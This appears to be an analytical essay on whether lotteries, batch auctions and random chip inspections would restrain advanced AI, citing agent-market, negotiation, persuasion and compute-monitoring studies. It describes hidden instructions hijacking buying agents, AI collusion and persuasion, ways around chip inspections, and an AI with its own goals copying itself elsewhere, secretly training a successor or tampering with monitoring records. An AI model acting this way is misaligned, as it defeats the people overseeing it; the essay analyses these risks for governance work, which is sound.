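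Aldridge reports that several of the most effective remedies are batch auctions that give every trade in a block one price. A builder who buys before a customer and sells afterwards makes no profit, because both trades get the same price. But the builder can still leave a transaction out, and some traders would pay it to exclude a rival's. Customers can also send their trades privately to a builder who promises not to exploit them, but they have to trust the promise. Aldridge favors hiding orders until they trade, and discloses a link to a company developing such a system.

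Updating a pool's price more often may reduce its loss on each arbitrage trade, but it also leads to many more trades. Using prices from June to August 2026, Adadurov and colleagues calculate that updating every second instead of every 12 seconds would cut the typical price change the pool misses by 84.5%. They also cite their own earlier simulations, in which one-second steps raised the number of arbitrage trades between ordinary and blockchain exchanges by 535%.

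In April 2025 Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, began to auction a head start. For one minute, the winner's transactions skip a 200-millisecond delay that applies to everyone else's. As with TSX Alpha's paid exemption from its speed bump, being faster is still profitable, but some of the money goes to the operator.

A network could instead use a public random number to order the transactions. Traders would then have a reason to send many copies of the same transaction, as they do under a random speed bump. The builder would also have to fix the contents of the block before the number was published. Otherwise it could add or remove transactions until the random order suited it.

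## Whether these designs would restrain an advanced AI

An advanced AI could act faster than people, know more, predict better, argue well and run as many copies of itself as its computers allow. How much a lottery, a batch auction or a random inspection would restrain it depends partly on whose goals the AI serves.

A person may use AI to outdo other people, as resellers do with booking programs and some researchers do with grant applications. The evidence is best for this case, because visa lotteries, exchanges and research funders have already dealt with people whose software worked faster or longer than a person could. The institution can also refuse or fine the person or company behind the software.

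AI agents may also compete with one another, each buying, selling or bargaining for its own user. Most of the evidence about them comes from simulated markets and one small market with real goods.

An AI system might instead pursue its own goals, against the wishes of the people who run it. People set the agents' goals in all the experiments described below, so the results show what agents can do but not what an AI with other goals would try. There is only reasoning by analogy for that case, along with proposals for checking the companies that build AI.

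### Six premises

The argument that these designs would restrain an advanced AI depends on six premises:

1. The AI seeks its advantage inside an institution that enforces its rules.
2. The advantage comes from speed or prediction, which these designs cancel, and not from better judgment, persuasion or resources, which they leave.
3. The institution can tie each entry to a distinct person or principal, meaning whoever an agent acts for.
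4. Nobody, including the AI, can steer the draw.
5. No easier route to the same gain runs outside the institution.
6. The people who run the institution want the design, and keep it when their rivals do not.

A design may still help if one of these is only partly true, but the AI can then benefit from some of its ability.

### Harm within the rules

Enforcing the rules is not enough if an agent can do harm while obeying them. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) looks for such harm in a simulated court, where a plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A rules file sets what each move costs and which other moves it blocks. For example, a bankruptcy filing blocks motions and document requests for 60 steps. The judge rules at random with set probabilities, and a permissive judge grants more requests and punishes abuse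 less often than a strict one.

Badhe compared four kinds of player. Counting a settlement as half a win, a set of hand-written rules won 25% of its cases and the language model GPT-4o won 43%. GPT-4o with a small learning program that chose its tactics won 57%, and a program trained by trial and error won 74%. This order did not hold in a separate league where every player met every other, and the trained program did better than only the hand-written rules.

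The players found sequences of moves that were abusive together, although each move was proper on its own. In one, a party kept asking for documents, which raised the other side's costs, and made settlement offers between requests. It kept each request moderate enough not to risk punishment.

Badhe suggests "light randomization in scheduling" but did not test it. It might spoil tactics that depend on timing, such as filing just before a deadline, but it would do little against repeated document requests, which burden an opponent through their number. The judge's rulings were already random, and the trained program could see how likely each judge was to grant a request or punish abuse, so it could plan around the odds. Badhe also proposes making a party pay when it imposes much higher costs on its opponent than it bears, which deals with the volume directly. Harsher punishment had no visible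 effect. The average score for abusive play was 24.6 with the judge least inclined to punish and 25.7 with the judge most inclined to, although Badhe's text says that stricter judges reduced it.

The simulation is weak evidence about real courts. Its rules are crude, and the trained program earned points for adding to its opponent's burden, so that result is unsurprising. The hand-written rules had the highest scores for abuse and lost the most cases. Still, the document requests show a gap in the argument, since a rule that every player obeys can leave plenty of room for an advantage that randomness doesn't reduce. Real courts can change their rules to close such loopholes, though probably more slowly than an AI could find new loopholes.

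An AI with its own goals would have to obey an institution only while it wanted something from the institution, such as money, a licence or computing time.

### The reward for answering first

Where AI agents shop for people, a business can gain more from replying faster than from making a better offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents ordered meals or building work for customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. Buying agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, so the first was chosen less than five times as often as the third.

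Batch auctions address a similar problem. The platform could hold all offers for a minute and then pass them on together in random order, though nobody appears to have tested this. If a buying agent still took whichever offer it read first, each of three sellers would win a third of the time. Replying faster would no longer help a seller, but neither would offering a lower price. For sellers to compete on price, the buying agents would also have to learn to compare offers.

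### Bargaining skill

Drawing turns at random does not cancel an advantage in bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the haggling. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

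The software picked at random which agent could act next, so a faster model had no head start. Opus still sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the average price was about $20. A Haiku agent sold one broken folding bicycle for $38, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65.

People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading odds and ends through models from the same company, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets. But speed cannot explain the gap, because the turns were random.

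Other studies also find gaps, but they don't consistently show that the most capable model gets the best deal. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and bargain with suppliers. For every $100 a supplier could cut from its price, Claude Opus 4.7 got about $81 on average, and the weakest bargainer, Kimi K2.6, got about $60. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models on real products such as cars and electronics. Changing the selling model altered the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with only 2.6 for the buying model. Within one family of models, larger versions did better than smaller ones in both roles.

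However, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results, except within Google's Gemini series. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that when there was more money to divide, GPT-5.2 as a buyer left more of it to the seller than smaller OpenAI models did. Capable models may bargain gently because of how their developers trained them. That offers little protection, since a developer could train them to be tougher. A user might find it harder to make them tougher, because instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices in Project Deal.

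Unlike random turns, a batch auction can remove haggling. If 50 people sold identical bicycles in one auction, everybody would trade at the same price. This works for shares and other standard goods, but not for one broken bicycle, a salary or a legal settlement. Even in a batch auction, a better agent would judge better how much to bid.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to counter, because random selection can hide whom to persuade but doesn't make anyone less persuadable. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI agent rewrote a product's description after seeing competitors' sales figures. The new text raised the product's market share among AI shoppers by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, although the product itself hadn't changed.

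Bansal and colleagues tried cruder methods, such as invented awards, fake reviews and hidden instructions telling the buying agent which restaurant to choose. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest seller.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, measured what a dishonest seller gains over time. Their agents played thousands of games in a public competition that included both AI agents and people. In each game, a seller described 20 products, one at a time, to a buyer who couldn't see their quality. The agents always recommended good products and randomly varied how often they also recommended bad ones.

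A sensible buyer can put up with some dishonesty. Suppose half the products are good, a good one is worth £1.50, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is £1. If the seller recommends every good product and half of the bad ones, two thirds of the recommended products are good, so each is worth £1 on average and the buyer just breaks even. Any more dishonesty and the buyer should ignore the recommendations. In general, the share of bad products that a seller can recommend before this happens is

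*p*/(1 − *p*) × (*v*/*c* − 1)

where *p* is the share of good products, *v* is what a good one is worth and *c* is the price. The limit is 100% if this comes to more than one.

In games where even a randomly chosen product was worth its price, recommending everything raised sales from 61% to 81% of the maximum. In the other games, it cut sales by 7 percentage points. Across all the games, buyers grew warier of sellers who recommended everything, and purchases from those sellers fell by 12 points more from early to late rounds than purchases from honest sellers did. Repeated dealing therefore gave buyers some protection, but dishonesty was still profitable in the first group of games. More elaborate wording did not sell more than a plain template, so the gains came from what the seller recommended.

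Two experiments published in 2025 directly tested how well AI models persuade people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it won 64% of the debates in which one side was more persuasive than the other. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and more than 700 political questions. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its message to the listener. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

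Cheap AI persuasion weakens the case for sortition. A late draw protects a panel because nobody can afford to bribe or lobby a whole population in advance. But if a conversation with an AI costs 10p, talking to a million people costs £100,000. If those conversations raise support for a proposal from 50% to 55%, the chance that a majority of a randomly drawn panel of 15 supports it rises from 50% to 65%, without anyone needing to know who is on the panel. The draw still prevents the AI from concentrating on the eight people whose votes would be enough. The organizers can also let both sides present their case to the panel, though a member who has talked to a persuasive program for weeks may not arrive with an open mind.

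### Who is behind the entries

Galat and Rizoiu also show why a rule for AI agents should limit how many each principal can enter, even if the extra ones can't win prizes. They entered five agents in the same competition. Four of them tried out changes at random, and the fifth, Milton, with few exceptions received only changes that had passed a preset test. In negotiation, a new pricing method that the four agents had tested over about 21,000 games improved results by 7 percentile points. A competitor with one agent would have had to lower its own score to learn the same thing.

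Distinct principals may still act together. Aldridge reviews evidence that trading and pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), competing pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any program that cut its price. Dou and colleagues (2025) found that simulated traders with private information learned to trade on it less aggressively, which increased their profits and made prices less accurate. Some held back to avoid punishment, while others did so because they had all learned the same biases. The second kind of collusion is harder to prevent because it needs no threat and persisted even in efficient markets. In a study by Agrawal and colleagues (2025), language models selling in a simulated market colluded more when they could talk to one another.

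A batch auction's protection depends on fast firms bidding against one another for an out-of-date offer, so collusion removes part of that protection. If two firms have learned to stop bidding at $10.03 for a share now worth $10.11, they split the purchase and keep eight cents a share. An identity check can't detect this, because the firms are separate. Collusion weakens a lottery less, because entrants with one ticket each can agree to share their winnings but can't get more tickets by doing so.

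A single AI model may also act for many people. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in a draw use the same model to apply. All 400 are real people who pass the identity check, so the draw is fair between people. But if the model had its own goals, it would have some influence over 40% of the entries. This would matter if the prize were money or computing time that the model managed for its users, but hardly at all for visas, which only the named person can use. Counting the people behind the entries would not reveal the shared model, so the institution would also need to know which models its entrants use.

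### Mistakes in the draw

An AI might not need to break a random number generator if the people who run the draw make mistakes. Galat and Rizoiu found three failures in their own system, all caused by the same programming error. For 54 minutes, some agents sent plain messages when the experiment called for persuasive ones. For about 32 hours, Milton's prices in some negotiations followed the random variations meant for the test agents. For 94 minutes, a new selling rule did not run. The researchers found these failures by comparing what the agents had done with what the design required. Unlike them, an institution facing a capable AI would have an opponent looking for such errors.

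Most draws are much simpler than that system, which makes them easier to protect. To change the result of the IETF's committee draw, for instance, an AI would have to alter either the public lotteries it relies on or a list that thousands of people can copy before those lotteries take place. This premise is one of the easier ones to satisfy, as long as the institution doesn't let an AI with a stake in the result run the draw. The steps after the draw are harder to secure, because an AI can try to deceive or persuade whoever has to visit the factory or turn away people without tickets.

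### Routes around the institution

A lottery can make cheating more attractive without making it easier. Suppose a prize worth £100 goes to whoever asks first. An AI can always be first by spending £30, for a gain of £70. It could also tamper with the booking system at a cost of £50, including the risk of punishment, but that would gain only £50, so it races. If the institution replaces the race with a draw among ten people, an honest entry is worth £10 on average. Tampering still gains £50 and is now the better choice. To prevent this, the institution would have to raise the cost of tampering above £90.

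In the market that Bansal and colleagues simulated, sellers could gain an advantage by hiding instructions to buying agents. A seller that can slip a command into a buying agent's instructions doesn't need to answer first, so a platform that batched offers without filtering out such commands would leave the worst sellers with their advantage.

When one route is closed, people rarely move all their effort to others. Brazil's audits seem to have pushed some corruption into services that the auditors didn't examine, but corruption still fell in the services they did examine. An institution that no longer has to police a race can also put more effort into guarding the other routes. These points apply less to an advanced AI than to a mayor. A mayor knows a few ways to steal, and each takes effort to learn, while an AI that can quickly search thousands of options would be more likely to find the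 easiest one left. An AI with goals of its own might also have routes that no person has, such as copying itself to a badly guarded computer instead of entering a lottery for computing time.

### Who would adopt the designs

Exchanges have kept continuous trading partly because they sell faster access. Markets for AI agents are newer, and their rules are not yet fixed. Aldridge notes that open standards now exist for connecting agents to tools, letting them pay and identifying them, but none determines who gets a scarce resource when many agents want it. A platform could therefore adopt batch auctions or lotteries before anyone has invested heavily in being fastest.

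A platform might not want to adopt these designs. If it holds offers for a minute and a competitor answers at once, impatient customers may go to the competitor, as may sellers with fast agents. Customers are also unlikely to demand protection from stronger agents if, like the people in Project Deal, they can't tell that they got a worse price.

Adoption is more likely when one body controls something that everybody needs and can make the rule a condition of getting it. A platform with few rivals could do this, and so could a government that decides who may import advanced computer chips.

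### Random checks on AI chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring these chips to check whether developers obey limits on training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, at random times so that the owner couldn't swap in false data just beforehand. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would have to produce training records that match the fingerprints.

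The inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden training run. If the run used a share *q* of the owner's chips, and each chip saves *f* fingerprints a day on average over *t* days, then one random chip holds evidence with probability *q*(1 − e^(−*ft*)). To find at least one with probability *P*, the inspectors need to check

ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*ft*)))

chips. Take an owner with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ calculations. On H100s, that run would take 3,820 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one by the end. A random chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and 63 checks a month give a 90% chance of finding some.

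The owner gains almost nothing by spreading the run out. If the owner uses 382 chips for 300 days, each check is a tenth as likely to find evidence, but the inspectors come ten times. The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many checks are needed each year for a 90% chance of finding evidence.

| Size of the forbidden run (calculations) | Owner with 100,000 chips | Ten million chips worldwide |
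|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | 58 |

Large runs are easier to catch than small ones. As chips get faster, the same run needs fewer of them, so catching it takes more checks. With ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that catching runs of 10²⁵ calculations would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

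The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because fingerprints from before the limit prove nothing. It also leaves out untracked chips, including many sold before such a system existed. Several owners could each lend a few chips to a joint run, which inspectors can counter only by treating all the owners' chips as one stock. A developer could also split a large run into many small ones, each starting from the results of the last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests requiring every run to start from random numbers that an inspector can reproduce, so that it can't secretly build on an earlier run. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it without detection.

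### What has happened since 2023

Practical work has concentrated on where chips are rather than what they compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, partly to keep them from China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends several checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge, could introduce within about a year. Inspectors could visit data centers and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the export records. The agency could also pick chips at random and require their owners to send them to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours.

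If an owner of 2,000 chips has smuggled 200 of them abroad, 22 requests for randomly chosen chips have a 90% chance of including at least one smuggled chip. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers already replace about nine faulty chips a year for every 2,000. But 22 requests a year would be more than twice the number of chips that an owner of 2,000 normally replaces, though they would hardly matter to an owner of 100,000, who replaces about 450. A smuggler might have time to fly a requested chip back, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, which would make it harder to send a chip from somewhere else.

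Random sampling doesn't help if inspectors mistake a fake for the real thing. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced the missing servers with non-working copies that carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work and, for more certainty, make a running chip prove its identity with its built-in secret key.

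Chips can also help prove their own location. A signal in fiber-optic cable travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds can't be much more than 200 kilometers away. Nvidia is developing a version of this. In March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

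Checking how developers use their chips is further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates surprise inspections as possible now, but says they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. It also cites a judgment by Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how members of an international agreement could enforce limits through hardware, but leaves aside legal and commercial obstacles and consumer graphics chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't be confident that the chips aren't training a forbidden model.

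Random sampling keeps owners from guessing which declared chips inspectors will pick, but it doesn't catch owners who leave chips off the list. The standard example of this problem is Iraq, where the IAEA failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program before 1991 because it mainly inspected facilities that governments had declared. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a central register of chips and their owners, and want inspections to be only one of several sources of information.

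These checks are aimed at companies and governments, but they could also catch an AI with its own goals if it secretly tried to train a successor on its developer's chips, because that training run would leave fingerprints like any other. This assumes that the AI can't alter the software that saves the fingerprints and doesn't write the training records that inspectors compare them with. If developers use AI systems to maintain that software and write those records, inspectors would need a separate source for each.

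### Safeguard or diversion

Randomness is attractive mainly because it requires no insight into the AI. An inspector who picks chips at random doesn't need to know what the developer intends or how its model reasons, and a better model is no better at guessing the result of a fair draw. Random inspection can also take little work. In the example above, inspectors check 63 of 100,000 chips each month.

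Skeptics reply that when chance removes the reward for speed, the stronger side puts its effort into persuasion, bargaining or finding a way round the rules, and an advanced AI might be better at those than at racing. Evidence from Project Deal and the political experiments supports them on bargaining and persuasion. But a race also wastes money and shuts out anyone without fast software, so ending it can be worthwhile even if other advantages remain.

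Skeptics also object that choosing by chance wastes useful ability. In the simulated market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the platform showed them the three best matches. They did better than a random choice among businesses that met all of a customer's needs, because they also compared prices. A lottery among those businesses would have lost that benefit. In Project Deal, people with the stronger agent completed about two more deals each, and some of those deals probably would not have happened otherwise. Skill adds no such benefit when agents haggle over the price of a deal that both sides would have made anyway, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

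This objection is much weaker against random inspection, which doesn't take a contract or a place from the most capable candidate. The problem with inspection is the damage one undetected violation could do. A 90% chance of detection would probably deter a company that would lose its business if caught, but it still leaves one forbidden training run in ten undiscovered. An AI that expected its developer to retrain or replace it anyway would have less to lose than the company, and might accept those odds.
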